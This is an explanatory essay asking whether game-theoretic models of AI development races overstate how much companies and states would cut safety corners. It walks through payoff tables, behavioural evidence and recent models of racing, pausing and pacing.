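# Do AI race models overstate racing? The evidence from behavioural game theory

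## The claim and the game theory behind it

In an AI race, companies or states compete to reach more capable AI first, and each can go faster by spending less effort on safety. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a natural way to study such races. *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early and much-cited model in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first. Models of this kind often predict racing, which means that rivals develop AI faster or less carefully than they would jointly choose. The rivals all end up worse off than if they had held back together.

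The prediction matters for policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Other heads of American AI firms soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The usual objection is that whoever slows down hands the lead to someone else. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) address the same objection to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Critics argue that a state does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even if everyone can see that the race may end in catastrophe.

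One general reason to doubt this is that people often don't play games the way equilibrium theory predicts. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play what later became the prisoner's dilemma one hundred times. In theory both should have "defected" every time, but they did not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). AI developers may also depart from the theory, in which case the race models overstate racing. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which reports the one experiment framed closely on an AI race, found that participants often chose the unsafe option, even when it could bring them a 90% risk of a setback.

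### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose once between Safe (slower development with precautions) and Unsafe (faster development that adds risk), without seeing the other's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to set out the reasoning of people who favour a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

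| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B plays Safe, A gets 3 from Safe and 4 from Unsafe. If B plays Unsafe, A gets 0 from Safe and 2 from Unsafe. Unsafe is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both play Unsafe and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had played Safe. Each player does best as the only one to play Unsafe, second best when both play Safe, third best when both play Unsafe, and worst as the only one to play Safe. Any two-player game with this ranking is a prisoner's dilemma.

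A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If both firms play Safe, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to Unsafe. If only one plays Safe, that firm can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by switching. If both play Unsafe, a firm that switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Both playing Unsafe is therefore the only equilibrium.

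Dominance and equilibrium lead to the same outcome here, but the argument from dominance requires only that each player knows its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Where no strategy is dominant, a player must also correctly predict what the other will do, which is much harder.

Backward induction means solving a game by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. Suppose A chooses first and B sees the choice. If A plays Safe, B gets 4 from Unsafe and 3 from Safe. If A plays Unsafe, B gets 2 from Unsafe and 0 from Safe. B will therefore play Unsafe in either case. A can foresee this, so A expects 0 from Safe and 2 from Unsafe, and plays Unsafe. The same reasoning applies to a dilemma that the players repeat a known number of times. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both play Unsafe. Cooperating in the round before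 can't change that, so both play Unsafe there too, and so on back to the first round.

If neither firm knows which round is the last, the unravelling cannot start. Suppose each firm plays Safe until the other plays Unsafe, then plays Unsafe in every later round. A firm that plays Unsafe first gains 1 point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). With these payoffs, it is an equilibrium for both firms to follow this strategy as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. John Nash described the same strategy in his comments on Flood's draft. He also doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves, which was his explanation for what the two colleagues had done.

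### The stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the table above as a description of AI development. They lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophes such as loss of control over AI or a preventive war. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. They raise the payoff of joint restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation reduces those risks and brings benefits of its own.

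| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A has no dominant strategy. If B plays Safe, Safe gives A 5 and Unsafe gives 3. If B plays Unsafe, Safe gives A 0 and Unsafe gives 1. There are two equilibria, both firms playing Safe and both playing Unsafe, and both firms prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. As Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt*, the rational choice for each player depends on what that player believes about the other. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B playing Safe. Safe then gives A 5*p* on average, and Unsafe gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should play Safe if *p* is above one third. The exact threshold doesn't matter, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend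 their numbers to show only the order of the outcomes. In the textbook stag hunt, where hunting the stag together gives each player 4 and hunting a hare gives 3 regardless of what the other does, the threshold is three quarters.

Getting from one game to the other takes a fairly large change in payoffs, because joint restraint has to yield strictly more than racing alone. Doubts about the prize are not enough. If both yield 3, Unsafe is still never worse than Safe, and it is better against a rival that races. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that joint restraint does yield more in the case of superintelligence, given the dangers of the race, and that a state confident of its rival's restraint would have no reason to build. They concede that fear of the rival could still lead a state to build. For example, the United States might see a 10% risk of losing control of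 its own system and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States abstained. If it regarded both outcomes as equally fatal, it would build.

It is hard to tell from what AI companies' leaders say which table fits them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. A questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support pausing, provided that all his rivals did the same. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Their answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because players in either game prefer joint restraint to a joint race and would welcome a pause that bound everyone. The tables differ over what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped and would stay stopped. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, which suggests that he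 expects somebody to be tempted to race while the others pause.

In more elaborate models, whether Nash equilibrium predicts racing also depends on the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, racing can be an equilibrium only when the risk of disaster is low or intermediate, and pacing only when it is intermediate or high. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams set their safety levels by Nash equilibrium, and derive full safety for some parameter values.

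### The argument in four premises

The case that race models exaggerate racing comes down to this:

1. Race models predict racing because they assume Nash play.
2. People in comparable games race less than Nash equilibrium predicts.
3. An AI race is comparable to those games in the respects that matter.
4. Companies and states decide as experimental subjects do.

If all of this is true, there will be less racing than the models predict.

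The premise about Nash play is weaker than it looks. In a stag hunt, assuming Nash play does not by itself predict racing, so the modeller must also assume something about the players' beliefs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the assumption is barely needed, because a player who simply takes the higher payoff will race whatever they expect the rival to do. The assumption matters most in games where the prediction depends on a long chain of reasoning about what others will do. Two examples are the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each name a sum of money and the lower claim earns a bonus, and the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to stop or let a pot of money grow. People cooperate far more in some versions of these games than equilibrium predicts.

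Experimental subjects often compete harder than equilibrium predicts in contests, where players spend resources to raise their chance of a prize and do not get the spending back. Whether equilibrium overstates or understates competition therefore depends on which games count as comparable to an AI race, and someone who chose only the traveller's dilemma and the centipede game would have assumed much of the conclusion that it overstates competition. Experimental results also may not carry over to companies and states, even if the game on paper is identical, because a student who plays for a few dollars has no investors or voters to answer to.

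Even if this argument fails, the models could still overstate racing for reasons unrelated to how people play.

### What "overstate" can mean

The most obvious way a model can overstate racing, and the one that matters to forecasters, is by predicting more unsafe conduct than occurs. A model built on the prisoner's dilemma table predicts that firms will play Unsafe every time. If they play it 60% of the time, the model overstates the level of unsafe conduct by 40 percentage points.

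A model can also be wrong about how behaviour responds to incentives, even if it predicts the average amount of unsafe conduct correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han expected participants to play Safe more often as the maximum private risk of Unsafe development rose, but they found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. A regulator who relied on a model that assumes a strong response would expect too much from a heavier penalty.

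The case for a common rule, meaning a limit on development speed that binds every developer at once, rests on the gap between racing and a coordinated outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma table, each firm earns 3 points under joint restraint and 2 in a race, a gap of 1 point. Suppose we treat these numbers as real quantities here and each firm independently plays Safe 40% of the time. Each then earns 2.16 on average, and the gap shrinks only to 0.84. In that case, the model overstates the gap by a much smaller proportion than it overstates unsafe conduct, because much of the restraint is one-sided and the firm that shows it gets nothing. Evidence that people are more cooperative than the theory predicts may therefore do little to weaken the case for a common rule.

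### Wrong payoffs and wrong behaviour

If a model predicts a race but the firms hold back, the modeller may have written down the wrong payoffs. In that case the firms feared a disaster more than the model allowed, so they were playing a stag hunt, and their restraint was an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Alternatively, the payoffs may have been right, and each firm would have earned more by playing Unsafe but played Safe anyway, out of trust, habit or a failure to think far enough ahead. Behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play, addresses only the second case. In the first, the modeller needs better estimates of risk and profit, which laboratory experiments with students cannot provide.

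Experiments do not separate these faults cleanly. In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) argues that it is usually premature to claim that laboratory subjects violate Nash equilibrium. Experimenters have rejected only a joint hypothesis about the subjects' preferences, rationality and knowledge. They control the money, but not how much a subject minds leaving the other with nothing. Someone who would feel bad about taking 4 while a partner gets 0 may value that outcome at less than 3, and would then not be in a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, critics answer that a theory predicts nothing if its defenders may change the payoffs after every unexpected result.

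Race models avoid some of this difficulty when their payoffs stand for profit, market share or national power, which outsiders can at least try to measure. If people in a laboratory experiment don't play to maximise their money, that is relevant to such a model if the same motive also influences decisions in a company or a ministry, which may not be true of reluctance to exploit a stranger.

Reciprocity is harder to include in the payoffs. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that it can't be done even in principle, because whether an act was kind depends on what the other player could have done instead, and a payoff depends only on what happened. This matters for conditional cooperation, which is restraint that lasts only while the other side shows restraint. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. An AI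 company that behaved this way might be matching its rival in a stag hunt, calculating its own interest in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, or returning its rival's restraint even at a loss to itself. Its conduct could look the same in all three cases, but only in the last would it be departing from standard game theory.

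## Models that predict unsafe racing

The first premise, that race models predict racing because they assume Nash play, is only partly true of the best-known models. Some of the predicted racing comes from assumptions about the prize, the rival or the technology, and one group of models doesn't use Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour.

### A leader who can be undercut

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety reduces its progress by one unit, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, is how much less a team gets when a rival's AI works than when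 its own does. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care which team builds safe AI, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the second team gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average. To win instead, the second team has to make up the gap by setting its own safety just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an average payoff of almost *s* − *D*. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

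(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. That is *D*/*e*, or total safety if the lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 at enmity 0.5 and 0.2 at enmity 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with *D* as the lead over the second-ranked team.

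The second team's willingness to cut corners limits how safe the leader can be. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model to states developing a dangerous military technology, and derives the second team's safety as (1 − *e*)*D*/*e*, where *e* is enmity and *D* is the leader's lead. At enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, this is 0.2. The leader's safety is then 0.4, which makes the two teams' scores equal. If a tie goes to the leader, it wins and the second team never builds anything, but the leader would lose if it took any more care. Total safety would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

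The assumption of Nash play matters a lot here because neither team has a dominant strategy. If the second team kept its safety at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the leader could raise its own to 0.7 and still win. The second team would then get 0.35 on average, but could have got almost 0.5 by undercutting. If real teams pass up gains like this, races will be safer than the model predicts.

Even when teams play the Nash equilibrium, the model predicts partial safety rather than none. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Teams abandon all precautions only when µ is close to 0, or when they know they are exactly level. With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 2, the leader is far enough ahead to choose total safety in a quarter of races.

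The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster, depending on whether teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

| | Nobody's | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

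The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in the first row, but safer in the third, where enmity and µ are low. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

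In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume instead that a higher score only improves the odds, and they call the strength of this effect decisiveness. When decisiveness is close to zero, states choose total safety because cutting corners hardly affects who wins. The race generally becomes more dangerous as decisiveness rises. When it is high, and only then, it is worse for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. The race to cut safety therefore depends on an assumption about technology, that taking fewer precautions speeds progress and that a little more progress is enough to win.

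It is hard to say how decisive a real race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will see a race as more decisive when they are confident about the research, and cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily to build a bomb quickly. The example fits the model, although publishing openly is not the same as taking precautions.

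### Racing by imitation

The model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) produces racing without requiring developers to predict what their rivals will do. Two developers each need *W* rounds of work to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. A Safe developer pays a cost in every round and works at speed 1. An Unsafe developer avoids the cost and works at a speed *s* greater than 1, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. In each round the developers divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a prize *B*. But a developer that is always Unsafe loses everything with some probability, called the disaster risk. It may also be caught in any round and earn nothing from that round.

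When the race is short and the prize large, the round benefits hardly matter. Suppose an Unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one, and the payoff from two Safe developers sharing the prize is 1. Han and colleagues average payoffs over time, so finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. With a 60% disaster risk and the small round benefits left out, the payoffs are as follows.

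| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.2 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 1.2, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk rises to 70%, the payoff from being the only Unsafe developer falls to 0.9, and two Unsafe developers get 0.45 each. The game is then a stag hunt, with two equilibria.

Han and colleagues decide between such outcomes with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. They simulate 100 developers playing each other in pairs. The developers don't reason about each other's plans. From time to time, one compares its average payoff with another's, and the higher the other's payoff, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Very occasionally, a developer tries a new strategy at random. The model then gives the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run.

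Under these rules, a strategy tends to take over if it earns more than its competitor in a population split equally between the two. At a disaster risk of 70%, Unsafe earns an average of 0.675 in such a population and Safe earns 0.5, so Unsafe spreads. It spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% for a speed *s* of 1.5. Developers as a group do better if everyone is Safe once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation leads to a race that leaves everyone worse off. Below 33%, the group does better if everyone is Unsafe, so by this model's standard there is no reason to regulate.

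Up to a risk of about 67%, Unsafe is dominant, and imitation and Nash equilibrium both predict it. Between 67% and 78%, imitation predicts racing, although restraint is also an equilibrium. Above 78%, imitation predicts restraint, although racing is still an equilibrium. Because this model relies on imitation, evidence that people cannot carry out backward induction doesn't count against it. The relevant evidence would be about whom companies copy and how quickly.

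The racing depends on a large prize that can be won soon. In the main simulations, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit per round is 4. When developers need only 100 rounds to finish, Unsafe dominates at a risk of 60%. When they need many more than 10,000 rounds, the round benefits matter more than the prize and Safe strategies take over. Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move. It doesn't help in a short race, because a developer that starts Safe loses the prize to an Unsafe rival. With more than two developers in each race, a wider range of risks produces a harmful race.

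The result also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same race on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. In short races, they found much less Unsafe development than when everyone competes with everyone. The difference almost disappeared when they divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, so it seems to arise because well-connected developers earn more in total and are therefore copied more.

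Companies plausibly copy successful rivals in ordinary product markets, but a race to superintelligence may happen only once. In that case, no developer can see which strategy worked before choosing its own. A population of 100 developers playing many races describes that situation poorly.

### Racing when the prize has negative expected value

In Han and colleagues' model, an Unsafe developer can still expect to gain, but two models from 2026 predict racing even when a company expects to lose by reaching AGI.

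*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe. When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom when AGI arrives is higher. Above a critical market size, achieving AGI changes from an expected gain for a firm to an expected loss, but firms still race.

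Firms enter the race because staying out offers no protection. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Racing in this model thus depends on two assumptions, that being first is enormously valuable and that a firm that stays out is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and carefully, however, its competitors slow down too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

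The second model, by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and removes the size of the catastrophe from the decision altogether. Two players can deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI that works as intended, *q* the probability that it does, *C* the cost of a catastrophe to each player and *I* the investment that the deployer makes. Suppose that the first to deploy takes the whole prize. The expected payoffs are then:

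- Going first: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* − *I*
- Letting the rival go first: −(1 − *q*)*C*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*C*, is the same in both lines, so going first is better whenever *qV* exceeds *I*. For example, let *V* be 100, *q* one half, *C* 300 and *I* 10. Going first yields −110 and letting the rival go first yields −150. If *C* is ten times as large, the payoffs are −1,460 and −1,500, and going first is still better by 40.

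Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values of *V* for which a player deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the example with *C* at 300, it runs from 20 to 320. The lower end depends only on the investment and the chance of success, while the upper end rises with *C*, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. A player who believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts the rival's chance of success at 40% instead of 50%, letting the rival go first yields −180, and the advantage of going first grows from 40 to 70. That advantage now also rises with *C*.

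The algebra is correct, but it compares going first only with letting the rival go first. If neither player deploys, both avoid the catastrophe and get 0, which is better than −110. A player that is sure its rival will wait will therefore wait too. This is true throughout the suicide region, because deployment there has a negative expected value by definition. Deploying is therefore not a dominant strategy there, and the situation looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

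Tan predicts a race because he assumes that, once one is under way, the rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts this with models where players choose whether to race at all and restraint can be stable. His assumption may be reasonable for companies that are already competing, but the dispute over race models is about how rivals behave. If there is a fair chance that the rival will hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again, because a player that goes first might cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

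The suicide region also depends on the winner-takes-all prize. It disappears if the follower would get half of the value of AGI, because going first then brings no advantage. A follower might also learn by waiting, which Tan's model rules out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long so that they can learn from a rival's experiment.

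### How much faster than under a common rule

None of these models estimates how much time a race would save or lose. Gan (2026) does so in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

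In this model, slowing down generally reduces the danger because safety research has more time to accumulate. A lab will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard (roughly, the risk of catastrophe) by enough to make up for what the lab loses by waiting. If a common rule binds all three labs, the only loss is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. A lab that chooses alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%. It also loses ground in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The lab therefore rejects any month of delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

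| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing, arrival date half as important for the prize** | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| **Racing, arrival date irrelevant to the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize accounts for more of the difference if it is removed first. Removing it first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement under a common rule. If each lab instead starts by taking full account of the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the improvement. Gan reports an average of 65% over the two orders. This average drops to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is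 25% instead of 75%.

Gan takes two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then sets the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates so that this share is a Nash equilibrium. The fitted value implies that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Because the model assumes a race, it cannot test whether labs race, but it can show what incentives would explain a race at that speed and how much more slowly the labs would go if they chose one speed together.

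No degree of sensitivity makes a 50% share an equilibrium if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In the second case, labs would spend more than half of their computing power on research even without a contest, because the danger is too small to deter them.

Adding labs makes the outcome worse in Gan's main version, as it does for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Two labs spend 11% on research, three spend 50%, and four spend the maximum of 95%. In this version, the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab is responsible for a smaller part of it as more join. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

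Gan also tests what happens if labs race less than he assumes. When he fits the model to a research share of 25% instead of 50%, the takeoff period lengthens only from 18 to about 22 months, and the probability of catastrophe is still 66%, compared with 6% under the common rule. If just one lab adopts the very low share of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. By these estimates, a model could overstate the labs' research effort by a factor of two and still be roughly right about how much they would gain from a common rule.

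## Models in which restraint can be an equilibrium

Each lab in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so it cannot respond to what its rivals do. In two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, firms can observe and respond to each other. The firms care only about profit and make no mistakes in reasoning, yet in both papers they can hold back in equilibrium.

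### Stopping at a threshold

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, which it cannot reverse. A firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the hazard, the rate at which a disaster might permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

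A firm that continues a moment longer raises all its later profits by some proportion but risks losing them all. If its rival has stopped, continuing is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard. The threshold is the first point where this stops being true for a firm that is level with its rival.

In one of the paper's examples, each unit of progress raises the value of a firm's prize at a rate of 30%. Progress also wins market share from the rival, which adds 50% when the two firms are level. The hazard starts at 20% and grows at a rate of 40% per unit of progress. The threshold comes after about 3.5 units, when the hazard reaches 80%, the sum of the two gains.

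If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past this point. If one firm has already stopped when the other reaches the threshold, the second firm stops too, because it would lose more from the added danger than it would gain in profit. If both are still going when they reach the threshold, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop for the same reason. Stopping therefore ends the danger immediately. A firm that continues does best if its rival stands still, because a rival that moves on takes market share and may prolong the danger. Even then, the firm gets less than it would by stopping, so both firms stop.

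This is backward induction, and with two firms it takes only two steps. It produces restraint here, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times it destroys cooperation. Each additional firm adds a step, so one more firm has to reason correctly.

However, the firms stop late. When both advance together, neither gains market share, so only the 30% counts as a gain for the pair. If they could agree on a common stopping point, they would stop when the hazard reaches 30%, after about one unit of progress. The probability of a disaster by then is 22%, compared with 78% by the threshold. The paper also gives a lower limit for equilibrium stopping points, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start. In the example, this is about 1.9 units, with a 44% probability of disaster. The firms eventually stop, but they still race in the sense that they go further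 than they would jointly choose.

The result also assumes that stopping is irreversible and that the danger ends when development does. In a later version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh defend the first assumption by arguing that a firm might find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. If firms could easily restart, the threat to do so could sustain a race beyond the threshold, although it could also support an earlier stop. If the technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped, firms are restrained by how fast the hazard is rising, not by how high it is. A uniformly higher hazard then prolongs the race, because firms that already face severe risk have less future profit to protect.

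### Slow news and distrust

A firm may not learn straight away that its rival has stopped. Until it does, the rival loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. Equilibria in which both stop also exist.

News may have to travel very slowly for endless racing to be an equilibrium. In another example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50%, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%, the hazard is a constant 100% and firms discount future profit at 10%. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if news takes at least 15 units of time to arrive on average. A disaster would arrive after one unit on average, so slow news alone is a weak explanation for racing in this case. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a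 stop. Each firm would still rather stop second than first, so both may keep racing for a while, but the expected delay shrinks in proportion to the time that news takes.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be facing a "crazy type", meaning a rival that never stops whatever happens. Such a rival need not be mad. A company that thought the danger was negligible would behave in the same way. The outcome depends on trust, which here means the probability that each firm assigns to its rival being rational:

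- With low trust, every equilibrium is an endless race, even if both firms are in fact rational.
- With intermediate trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together at once and another in which they race forever. Neither firm is willing to stop first.
- With high trust, stopping first can pay. Endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely in every equilibrium, and more so as trust rises.

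With the numbers above and news that takes two units of time on average, the boundaries between these zones are at about 9% and 17% under the paper's formulas. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%. So little trust is enough for a firm to stop because, at a hazard of 100%, the race is nearly worthless compared with a joint stop. A firm has to trust its rival more before it will stop if the technology is less dangerous. At a hazard of 60%, for example, the low-trust zone extends to 38% and the intermediate zone disappears.

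Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always make restraint easier. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes it safer to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. If trust is about 8%, the firms can stop together in equilibrium when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. They can only race when it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile when it takes less than 0.6. A policy that made AI companies somewhat more transparent to each other could therefore backfire if they trusted each other very little. At an average delay of two units, however, this would require each to be more than 80% sure that its rival would never stop.

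### Keeping pace with safety

Few proposals for restraint would have companies stop permanently. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can choose any development speed between zero and a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research, which the firms do not control, raises a safety threshold at a constant rate. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below this threshold. If that firm is above it, both firms face a risk that can grow with the distance, and pausing does not end the risk until the threshold catches up with the leading firm.

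The paper compares a racing strategy, in which a firm always develops at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance as it rises. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it develops at full speed, while the leader decides whether and when to wait.

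Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum development speed. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, we can compare it directly with what firms gain from speed. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give an endless race the same value.

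| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| **From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α** | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α** | Pacing | Above 1 |

The lower boundary comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both pace. Racing makes both firms' technology grow faster by 1 − *g*, and each unit of joint progress raises profits at a rate of α − β. If this gain exceeds the hazard, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, and either can start a race.

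The upper boundary concerns a leader at the safety threshold whose rival always races. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard outweighs the lost growth, the leader slows down even though its rival won't, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the boundaries, the firms face a problem like a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and firms discount the future at a rate of 3. If the firms start level at the safety threshold, each gets 0.40 from pacing and 0.34 from racing, measured relative to its initial profit. But a firm cannot get the better outcome by slowing down alone. If a leader with a small advantage paces until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

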